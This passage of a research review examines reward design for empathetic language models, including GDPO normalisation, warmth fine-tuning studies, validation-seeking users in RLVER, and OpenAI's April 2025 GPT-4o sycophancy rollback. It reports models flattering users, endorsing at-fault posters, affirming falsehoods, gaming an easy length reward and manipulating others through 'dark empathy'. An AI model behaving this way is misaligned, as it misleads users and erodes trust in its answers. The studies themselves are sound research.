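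The researchers generated comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model and trained policies on them with DPO in several ways. Training on one reward's comparisons ignored the other reward. Keeping only the pairs on which both rewards agreed removed every example of a conflict. Labelling pairs by a weighted sum of the rewards limited the policy to one trade-off between them. All of these methods missed large parts of the Pareto front. Maximising the first reward while keeping the second above a set minimum came close to the front, as did MOPO's policies.

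In an even smaller test with three possible actions, two of them undominated, MOPO gave those two equal probability. Ruth Chang objects to settling hard choices by tossing a coin, so she would presumably object to this result.

For language models, the researchers started from Zephyr-7B and compared methods on helpfulness, humour and harmlessness. Three reward models, not people, scored the replies, and higher scores are better.

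| Training | Helpful | Humour | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs where the goals agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

PARM, a 2025 method, trains a single model for all weights and, like Rewards-in-Context, gives the model the weights as an input. MOPO and PARM both dominate all three older approaches, which is fair evidence that methods have improved. Agnihotri and colleagues call MOPO's balance the best, but PARM is ahead on harmlessness, so neither dominates the other. When they trained a much smaller model on helpfulness and harmlessness alone, MOPO scored 0.29 on helpfulness and 0.26 on harmlessness, while PARM scored 0.28 and 0.24. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

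### How normalisation changes the weights

Teams that use GRPO usually add the rewards and then rescale the totals within each group of replies. The rescaled total, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours a reply. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) showed that adding the rewards before rescaling loses information.

Two replies are each scored 0 or 1 on two goals. If one reply meets neither goal and the other meets one, their totals are 0 and 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.707 (using the sample formula, which divides by one less than the number of replies), so the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the better reply meets both goals, the totals are 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414. The advantages are still −0.707 and +0.707, so the better reply gets the same advantage for meeting both goals as for meeting one.

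Liu and colleagues' remedy, GDPO, rescales each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. The better reply gets +0.707 for meeting one goal and +1.414 for meeting both. A final rescaling across the whole batch of prompts keeps the totals from growing as developers add goals.

Adding first also lets the reward with the larger spread take over. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns music into computer programs, warns that this can happen even when the other rewards have substantial weights. Suppose three replies to the frightened user have the scores of A, B and C, and both goals have equal weight. The advantages are:

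| Reply | Added first, both scales 0–1 | Added first, empathy scale 0–5 | Rescaled separately, either scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.10 |
| B | −1.00 | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| C | 0.00 | −0.94 | 0.09 |

Changing the empathy scale turns C from a neutral reply into one that training suppresses, even though the weights stay the same. Rescaling each reward separately gives the same result on both scales and treats A and C as nearly equal. B still comes last because the method then adds the rescaled rewards together.

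*BalCapRL* (2026), on training models to caption images, proves that adding rewards before rescaling them makes all combinations with the same total indistinguishable. Rescaling each reward separately often distinguishes them, but not always. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two replies meet only the first of two goals and a third meets only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO provides no training signal. With equal weights, GDPO provides none either, because the two sets of rescaled rewards are exact opposites and cancel out. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the example as a case where GDPO does better.

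Cancellation could do more damage when the empathy score is unreliable. Suppose one reply scores 0.71 on empathy and 0.40 on accuracy, and another scores 0.70 and 0.90. Adding the scores before rescaling clearly favours the second reply. Rescaling each score separately, as GDPO does, makes the 0.01 gap in empathy count as much as the 0.50 gap in accuracy, so both replies get an advantage of zero. Scores rarely cancel exactly in larger groups, but GDPO will still amplify small differences in empathy, the kind that Shi and colleagues found language-model judges least able to assess.

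None of the comparisons of training methods described here includes empathy. The closest they come is humour, and the GDPO experiments use rewards that a program can check. In the first experiment, models learned to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the format was right 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Some teams have adopted a simpler fix, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In this experiment, it gave an accuracy of 29.3% and the right format 0% of the time.

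In coding tests with rewards for passing test cases and for short, correct answers, GDPO raised the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO's pass rates were about the same as GRPO's, but its programs had fewer bugs.

### When one goal is easier than the other

Neither method prevents a model from improving on an easy reward while getting worse on a harder one. In the mathematics experiments, the models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping within 4,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words). Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 training steps while its correctness fell.

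Lowering the weight on length barely helped. With a larger model, DeepSeek-R1-7B, cutting that weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. Liu and colleagues then tried paying the length reward only when the answer was correct:

| Training of DeepSeek-R1-7B | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
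|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length paid only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length paid only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Training with GDPO alone reduced accuracy less than GRPO did, but the model still did worse on AIME than the original model. With the conditional reward, the trained model became more accurate than the original and still kept most answers short. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect after this change. GRPO matched or slightly outperformed GDPO on some of the other mathematics tests, so the claim that GDPO is consistently better is too strong.

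Sympathetic phrases are probably easier to learn than correct advice about medicines, so an empathy reward could rise faster than accuracy in the same way. The developers could give the empathy reward only to replies with an accuracy of at least 0.60. If every reply scores its version's average, A then gets no empathy reward, and its weighted total is 0.40 × (1 − w). B's total stays at 0.60 and C's at 0.90 − 0.55w, so B has the highest total at any empathy weight above about 0.55. No plain weighted sum could put B first. With the threshold at 0.61, B would lose its empathy reward too, and C would have the highest total at every weight.

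## What does rewarding empathy do to accuracy and honesty?

Withholding the empathy reward from inaccurate replies makes sense only if training for empathy would otherwise reduce accuracy. The best-known evidence that it does comes from an experiment that used no empathy reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) made five language models warmer by training them to imitate warm replies.

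### Five models trained to sound warm

Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite every reply in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models, ranging in size from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. They tracked warmth during training with the older GPT-2 score, which did worse than chance at picking out the more empathetic reply. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer than the original models'.

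The test questions all had checkable answers and covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The models answered in free text, as a chatbot would, and GPT-4o marked the answers. Before the warmth training, error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After it, they were higher by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

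The average rise was 7.43 points, which is a better estimate for an ordinary question than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. That range is above all four of these averages, so it must describe particular models or harder conditions.

The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a public summary of the study, gives an example of such an error. When asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945, an original model answered that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. Its warm version offered to explore "this intriguing piece of history together", said many people believe he escaped, and claimed declassified American documents supported the idea.

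Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence about the user to each question, such as a statement of sadness or a wrong belief ("I think the answer is London"). Both versions of every model made more errors when the user stated a wrong belief, but the increase was larger for the warm versions.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
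| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference, so sadness accounted for most of the effect of emotion. The researchers did not test fear, which is what the user with the medicine feels.

After warmth training, the models still scored about the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The warm replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

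Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the training text, so as a control the researchers trained three of the five models on the same replies rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates in these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Instructing the three models to be warm, with no training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but less than warm training did and less consistently.

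### Is warmth to blame, or the fine-tuning?

Shi and colleagues think the main cause is distribution shift. The models were trained on long, general conversations and then tested on short factual questions, and training on one kind of text can weaken performance on another. To test this explanation, they rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before. One version contained warm rewrites and another kept ChatGPT's original replies. If warmth were the problem, training on the original replies should have harmed performance much less.

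It did not. These are the changes in score, in percentage points, on three tests that both teams used:

| Model and training text | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original tone | −9 | −2 | −2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, warm | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B, original tone | −9 | −5 | −3 |
| Qwen3-8B, warm | −6 | −9 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), original tone | −3 | −14 | −10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), warm | −2 | −5 | −9 |

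The average loss was 6.3 points with the original tone and 5.9 with the warm one. A team that tested only the warm models would have seen a drop similar to the one in the *Nature* study and could easily have blamed it on warmth.

Each control has a weakness, though. A direct and concise style may suit factual questions, so the cold rewrites could have offset damage from fine-tuning. In the control used by Shi and colleagues, the original replies came straight from ChatGPT, while a model had rewritten the warm ones, so the two sets may differ in quality as well as tone. Shi and colleagues also trained their models on about five times as many conversations (counting repeats) as the earlier study used for its open models, with updates set to be twice as large. Heavier fine-tuning probably causes more distribution shift, which would make any effect of warmth harder to detect.

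The tests also differed, even when the benchmarks had the same name. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, in which a model must pick an option and cannot soften a correction or go along with a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues saw most of their losses in free text, and four of their five warm models maintained their performance on multiple-choice MMLU. The two sets of results are therefore easier to reconcile than the title *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* suggests.

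In the three models that were tested with a cold control, that control is good evidence that style caused much of the harm. The original-tone control shows that other teams can't assume the same about their own models. The missing experiment would compare warm, cold and unchanged replies to the same free-text questions, both when the user states a wrong belief and when they don't.

Instructions to be warm also had mixed effects. Shi and colleagues gave two models the warmth instructions from the *Nature* study. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%, perhaps partly because answers must match exactly and a chatty answer may not. Llama's score on GSM8K rose from 39% to 65%, apparently because the long prompt helped it organise its reasoning. But its score on a test of medical reasoning halved.

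### Knowing the answer and standing by it

A model can have learned a fact and still deny it when a user would prefer a different answer. The MASK test looks for this by comparing a model's answer in a neutral setting with its answer under pressure. It also checks whether the neutral answer was true.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues tried to remove the distribution shift by choosing 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine, safety and emotional support. GPT-4o answered them all warmly for one training set. For an "adaptive" set, it used a tone that suited the subject, such as direct for mathematics and firm for correcting the user.

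Warm training now did little harm to accuracy. Scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA stayed within three points of the starting values in all three models. But the MASK honesty score fell in every one:

| Model | Before | Warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

This result counts against the claim that warmth is not to blame, but doesn't refute it, because this experiment had no neutral version and MASK scores change a lot after any fine-tuning. In the first experiment, training on ChatGPT's original replies raised Qwen3's score from 0.31 to 0.63 and cut DeepSeek's from 0.68 to 0.42. The test also has only 125 questions, so a fall of 0.09, like Qwen3's, could be chance, though Llama's fall of 0.23 almost certainly isn't.

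The adaptive set is the closest thing to a control because it used the same prompts. All three models were less honest after warm training than after adaptive training, by 0.07 to 0.29. Some of that gap may come from the content of the adaptive replies rather than their tone, because a firm reply to a mistaken user also teaches the model to correct people.

Shi and colleagues also built a test called EMOFACT to measure how emotional wording affects answers to factual questions. They added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 questions, which gave 13,312 variants. They tested the base, warm and adaptive versions of Llama and DeepSeek. Emotional wording raised the honesty score in all six models, by 0.05 to 0.24, but medical reasoning got worse in five of them. Base Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, in part because it sometimes referred the user to a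 crisis service instead of answering the medical question.

The warm models were not consistently more fragile than the others. Warm Llama lost 4 points on medical reasoning, compared with 14 for base Llama. So the effect of sadness in the *Nature* study did not appear in these models and tests. However, few EMOFACT questions allow a free-text answer in which a model could drift towards agreeing with the user.

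All the training described so far was imitation. Shi and colleagues report a single run of reinforcement learning with an empathy reward, which they call preliminary. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, following the recipe from *PERM*. A judge model scored each reply for understanding the user, expressing that understanding and meeting the user's needs, and the reward combined the scores so that a low score on any of them was penalised. Smaller terms discouraged long replies and rewarded general quality, including accuracy, but the judge had no reference answers for checking accuracy.

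The score for counselling replies rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. TriviaQA fell from 0.35 to 0.29, and MASK fell from 0.26 to 0.20, a difference of seven or eight questions. Most other scores hardly changed. These results suggest that rewarding empathy may reduce accuracy and honesty, but they come from one model and one run, with no comparison run using a different reward, so they are weak evidence of how large the reduction usually is.

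### What a model learns from users who want to be told they are right

A more specific problem with rewards based on a user's reactions is that some users want agreement. RLVER rewards a model according to a simulated user's final mood, and 24.6% of its simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The model isn't told which ones. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model learns to recognise these users and agree only with them, or becomes more agreeable with everybody.

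They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in RLVER's environment and varied only the share of validation-seeking users, setting it to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They ran the training three times at each share except 12%, where they ran it once. The simulator was a newer model, Qwen3.6.

The test used 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a kind reply that also named a fault didn't count. Two language models from different families, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the replies without information about which model had written them. Where two human annotators agreed on a label, the two labelling models matched them at least 96% of the time.

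Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters, as judged by Qwen3.6. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. For every 10 percentage points of validation-seekers in the training mix, the endorsement rate rose by 3.1 points as judged by Qwen3.6 and 4.4 points as judged by Gemma-4. RLVER's ordinary mix was enough to raise the rate.

The researchers also added a request for honesty to the posts, asking the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong. The request gave no measurable protection. Across the six runs at 24.6% and 50%, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with the request and 12.7 points without it, a difference within the margin of error. The request had little effect even on the untrained model, lowering its endorsements by less than 4 points.

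Zhang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Models trained with more validation-seekers also drifted further from the starting model, but the effect remained when they compared models that had drifted equally far. It also remained when they reworded the requests, though the rise was smaller with a third, more lenient judge. They also replaced the mood score with a rating of the whole dialogue by a model that wasn't told what the user wanted or how to treat agreement. For posters who asked for honesty, the gap between training with 50% and with no validation-seekers was still 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 under the mood reward. The rating model could see how users reacted, which is probably how the users' wishes still affected the reward.

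The training conversations suggest that this happens because a user's first message gives little indication of whether they want agreement, and the model seldom challenged anyone. GRPO can only reinforce replies that the model produces, so it had few candid replies to reward. By the end of training, the model endorsed 92% of the users who wanted to reflect on or analyse their situation, up from 71%. This fits the theory of hidden context, which predicts that a learner unable to tell users apart will act on an average of their preferences.

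### A lower bar, but no worse at telling who is at fault

A model that endorses more at-fault posters may have become worse at recognising fault, or it may recognise fault as well as before and endorse people more readily. Signal-detection theory separates the two. It treats the model as if it formed a noisy impression of how justified each poster is and endorsed everyone above a certain bar. Discrimination, written d′, is how far apart the impressions of the two groups lie. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar:

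d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

H is the share of not-at-fault posters whom the model endorses, and F is the share of at-fault posters whom it endorses. z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

The untrained model endorsed 61% of the not-at-fault posters. The trends that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the Qwen3.6 judge's labels imply roughly these values after training with 50% validation-seekers:

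| | Untrained | Trained with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Endorses not-at-fault posters | 61% | 79% |
| Endorses at-fault posters | 34% | 50% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Criterion, c | 0.07 | −0.39 |

The criterion for endorsing a poster fell a lot, while discrimination (d′) between at-fault posters and the others rose slightly. If endorsement of at-fault posters had risen to 50% while endorsement of the others stayed at 61%, d′ would have fallen to 0.28. With Gemma-4's labels, the criterion falls further and discrimination shows no clear change.

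People who had done nothing wrong benefited from getting reassurance more often, but at-fault posters were worse off, including those who had asked for the truth. A single accuracy figure would not show this trade-off. If endorsement counts as correct for posters who are not at fault, and any other response counts as correct for those who are, the untrained model is right about 64% of the time and the trained model about 65%.

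The forum's verdict is a proxy for fault, since it records what one online community thought after hearing one side. This matters less when comparing models on the same posts. A greater limitation is that the controlled experiments used mainly one small model and one simulator, and tested only single replies. When the researchers repeated the 50% condition with Llama-3.1-8B, endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty rose by 18 to 22 points, but it also rose by 6 points in one Llama run without validation-seekers.

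### When the model is told what the user wants

In another version of the experiment, the model could read the user's goal during training, either in its instructions or in the user's first message, and it learned to adjust its endorsements to that goal. It endorsed at least 96% of posters whose stated goal was validation, whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated other goals, it endorsed those at fault 5 to 33 percentage points less often than the untrained model did, depending on the run and the judge.

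Zhang and colleagues compare this with a 2025 experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model trained on user feedback learned to single out the most susceptible users when it could see their traits. Such targeting spares people who want candour but harms those who are easiest to please. It also doesn't make the model fairer. After training, the verdict depended on the stated goal rather than the poster's conduct, so the model's endorsements reflected who was at fault no better than before.

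The trained model was still somewhat lenient when at-fault posters asked for honesty, endorsing them about 3 points more than the untrained model did. Most real users don't say what they want to hear, so the hidden-goal experiments are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

### Released models, and tests that saw nothing

The researchers also compared models released by other teams with the models they were trained from. They had preregistered a prediction that two of the released models, RLVER's GRPO model and MINT-4B, would endorse at-fault posters who ask for honesty more often than their starting models did. The prediction failed. RLVER's model endorsed these posters more often, by 3.1 points according to one judge and 5.6 according to the other, but for MINT-4B the judges' ratings showed changes of −0.4 and +2.6 points.

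Of the six released models with usable results, five showed the effect under both judges. Kardia-R1 rose the most, from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their starting points in data, reward and training method, so the comparison can't show that validation-seeking users caused the rise. The exception, MINT-4B, was trained on a third party's empathy ratings instead of the user's reactions, which might explain its result. But a smaller model from the same family, MINT-1.7B, showed the effect.

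Existing tests did not detect the change in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained. On a standard sycophancy test, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the untrained one. Scores on EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, did not vary with the share of validation-seekers. The ELEPHANT benchmark's measure of validation barely rose and sometimes fell, because it counts a warm reply as validating even when the reply also tells the poster what they did wrong.

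That measure combines two things that Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) try to separate in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*. They propose calling a reply sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply less sound, for example by leaving out a correction. Telling the frightened user that her fear makes sense meets the first two conditions at most. If the reply also lets her believe she can stop the medicine overnight, it meets the third. The rule is clear in a case like this, but the team has tried it on only 48 items so far, and judges may well disagree about when a reply has become less sound.

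### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and four days later it started withdrawing the update. As well as flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback.

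OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

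Adding user ratings to a reward function can make training favour flattery, even if nobody has changed the primary reward or decided to value flattery. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of the two, and a candid reply scores 0.80 on the primary reward and 0.30 on user ratings, while an agreeable one scores 0.60 and 0.90. The candid reply has the higher total if user ratings have less than a quarter of the weight. Above that, training favours the agreeable reply.

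OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The company says that its automated tests generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence because the model had been trained on the same kind of approval.

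This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Thumbs-up ratings are not an empathy reward, but like RLVER's mood score, they reward the model for pleasing people who want different things, some of whom will want agreement.

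### Comfort instead of help

A reply can also fail by leaving the question unanswered, even if it says nothing false and agrees with nothing wrong. Someone who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first needs to hear about unemployment benefits and health insurance. A reply that tells them to take their time and lean on their friends is kind and harmless, but it mentions neither. Ariel and Laban (2026), in *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, call this failure goal displacement.

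Raters use a deletion test to detect replies that offer comfort in place of help. They mentally remove every sentence whose only purpose is support and check whether the rest is still a useful answer. Version A of the support assistant would usually fail, since little of its reply remains without the comfort. A reply that comforted the user and then explained how to come off the medicine safely would pass, however warm it was.

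Ariel and Laban wrote 230 scenarios and scored 4,134 replies from 18 models. In 130 of the scenarios, some fact stood in the way of what the user wanted, such as a missed deadline, and half of these users were also in distress. Another 35 scenarios had users who only wanted support, and there the failure was the reverse, with the model offering solutions that nobody had asked for. These are the rates for six of the models:

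| Model | Comfort in place of help | Solutions in place of comfort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.0% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.3% | 5.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 13.1% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.7% | 34.3% |

The models did not always fail more often when the user was upset. GPT-4o failed in 31% of the scenarios where a calm user had an unworkable plan, but in only 3% of those where the user was also upset. Llama 3 8B showed the opposite pattern, failing in 22% of the calm scenarios and 54% of the upset ones. Newer and more capable models mostly avoid giving comfort in place of help, so a model can evidently be both warm and helpful. Offering unwanted solutions is a more persistent problem, and rewarding practical help could make it worse.

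Goal displacement overlaps little with sycophancy. In a separate set of 80 replies, human raters found 28 that were sycophantic and 6 that were displaced, and only 3 were both. A developer who tests only for sycophancy would miss half of the displaced replies.

Training on people's preferences doesn't always make a model more likely to offer comfort in place of help. Ariel and Laban tested three versions of the open model OLMo-2, one from each stage of its training. When users were distressed and a fact stood in their way, the pretrained model gave comfort in place of help 52.3% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning left that figure unchanged, and direct preference optimisation cut it to 13.8%. The exact figures are uncertain because language models scored the responses, and their scores agreed only moderately with those of independent human raters on whether comfort had replaced help.

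The two researchers wrote the scenarios and did most of the scoring, although independent raters largely agreed with them on a sample. The deletion test also doesn't check whether the advice is right, so it would pass a reply that gave the frightened user a detailed but dangerous schedule for coming off her medicine.

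## Can concern for others be part of the objective itself?

A model can earn a reward for sounding empathetic, or for leaving a user in a good mood, even if the user ends up worse off. A few researchers have taken the other route to encoding empathy and put someone else's welfare into what the agent maximises:

(1 − λ) × own reward + λ × other's reward

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives the other party. (It is not the Lagrange multiplier, which uses the same symbol.) At 0 the agent is selfish, at 0.5 it weighs both parties equally, and at 1 it ignores its own interests.

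### Concern in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 each instead of the 3 they would each get by cooperating.

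Adding concern for the other player changes the values as follows.

| Other player | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 × (1 − λ) | λ is above 0.4 |
| Defects | 5λ | 1 | λ is above 0.2 |

When λ is above 0.4, cooperating is always better. Cooperating with a defector requires less concern because it lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 3. When λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, the agent would therefore cooperate with a defector and defect against a cooperator, which few people would call fair.

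High values of λ cause a different problem. An agent that cooperates with a defector gets 0 while the other gets 5, which is worth 5λ to the agent. When λ is above 0.6, this is more than the 3 it gets from mutual cooperation, so the agent prefers to be exploited, even though the two players then get 5 in total instead of 6.

### Predicting people and caring about them

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) tested this formula on agents that played the game for 100 rounds. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise expected free energy, which in this study mostly amounts to maximising expected payoff. Each agent predicts its partner's next move from the moves so far. Some agents also learn a model of the partner, including the partner's own λ, and favour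 actions that would reveal more about it.

The agents choose with some randomness, so cooperation rises steeply with λ instead of jumping at a threshold. When both agents had the same λ and learned about each other, they both cooperated in 20% of rounds at a λ of 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7.

The researchers then separated perspective-taking (predicting what the partner will do) from concern (the weight λ). Two selfish agents never cooperated, even when they could learn about each other. Two agents with the same ability to learn and a λ of 0.6 both cooperated in 95% of rounds. But when an agent with a λ of 0.6 met a selfish one, it scored 4.99 points less per round than its partner, almost the largest gap the game allows.

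The payoffs largely guarantee these results. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 5λ − p − 1 more than defecting. This difference is negative for every p when λ is 0 and positive for every p when λ is 0.6. An agent that considers one round at a time therefore does better by defecting in the first case and cooperating in the second, whatever it predicts its partner will do. In one test, an agent with λ at 0.6 predicted an unconditional defector's moves almost perfectly, cooperated anyway and earned nothing. The study mostly demonstrates what its payoffs already imply, but it does show that making a system better at predicting people's behavior won't by itself make it considerate.

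An agent that plans further ahead can cooperate more without being more concerned for others. Against a partner that copies the agent's last move, an agent with a λ of 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it planned one round ahead and 95% when it planned two. Helpful behaviour is therefore weak evidence of concern when helping also benefits the agent.

An agent that is good at taking others' perspectives but cares little about them can use that skill to manipulate them. Albarracin and colleagues relate this to what psychologists call "dark" empathy. They say their results demonstrate the risk directly, because selfish agents that learn about their partners can exploit caring ones. However, selfish agents that didn't learn gained just as much, since defecting always gives a selfish agent the higher payoff in this game. Conversation offers more scope for manipulation. An assistant that can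 predict which reassurance will keep the frightened user talking could use this to help her or just to prolong the chat, depending on its objective.

The researchers suggest letting λ fall when a partner doesn't return the concern, but they haven't tested this. It would suit agents that trade with one another but would be much less suitable for a support assistant, because a distressed user who is rude still needs the correct advice about her medicine.

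### The robot and the cat

In an earlier experiment, Bussmann and colleagues tested the effect of a welfare term on an agent that had not been told what to avoid. They put a simulated robot in a room with a cat that wandered at random. The robot received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed in operation, up to 500 steps. When they collided, whichever was above or to the right harmed the other. The run ended if the robot was harmed, and the cat left the room if it was harmed.

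The cat was the only danger, so a selfish robot had a reason to get rid of it, and the most selfish robots harmed it most often. Robots that gave more weight to the cat learned more slowly and survived less well at first, but eventually learned to keep operating without harming it. They had learned from their own collisions that being hit was bad, and they applied the same value to the cat's position.

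A robot with an ordinary reward and a penalty of 100 for harming the cat also learned to avoid it. The welfare term's advantage is that nobody had to think of the cat beforehand. But the researchers had to build in a mechanism for swapping places with the cat, and it gave the robot the cat's location even when the cat was out of sight.

### Estimating what others want and how they are doing

The robot's method worked because collisions hurt both parties. It would fail for something that is rewarding only to the robot. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. An agent that projects its own preferences onto others could work hard to give them things they don't want.

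*EMOTE* (2023) relies less on literally swapping places. The learning agent watches what another agent does and constructs a situation in which the learner would have done the same. It then assumes the other agent values its actual situation the way the learner would value the constructed one. This could still go wrong when people do the same thing for different reasons, such as leaving a party out of boredom or fear.

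The agent also has to estimate the size of the other's gains and losses. *EMOTE* assumes that the two agents' rewards are comparable, and gives the inferred rewards a similar scale to the learner's own. *Be Considerate* acknowledges that different agents' rewards may have very different scales, and that choosing weights to correct for this is difficult. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a λ of 0.5 should cooperate with a cooperator, because cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2.5. If it underestimates the other player's payoffs by half, cooperating appears to be worth only 2.25, so it defects, as it would if λ were lower.

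Users' reports that they are pleased are a poor measure of their welfare, as are RLVER's mood scores. If the support assistant estimated the frightened user's welfare from how relieved she sounded, version A would get the highest estimate, and raising λ would give that error more weight.

With a good estimate, though, a welfare term would account for a reply's effect on the user, which scoring the reply alone can't do. An accuracy score gives a correct warning full credit even if its coldness leads the user to ignore it. Suppose C's blunt correction persuades 60 users in 100 to keep taking the medicine until they've seen a doctor, and B's gentler one persuades 70. A reward for the user's safety would favour B despite C's higher accuracy score. But developers seldom learn what users do after a conversation ends, so they would have to estimate that too.

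### Borrowing from human social drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's reward signals for clues to AI safety, thinks researchers do far too little work on what rewards should be. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend a few paragraphs on that question and the rest on how to maximise the reward. He argues that a powerful agent trained on the wrong reward would be indifferent to whether people live or die.

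One of his examples is a penalty for lying. In practice, this is a penalty for getting caught lying, because the reward function can penalize only the lies that are detected. A penalty for harming users has the same weakness, and much of the harm a chatbot does would happen where its developers can't see it.

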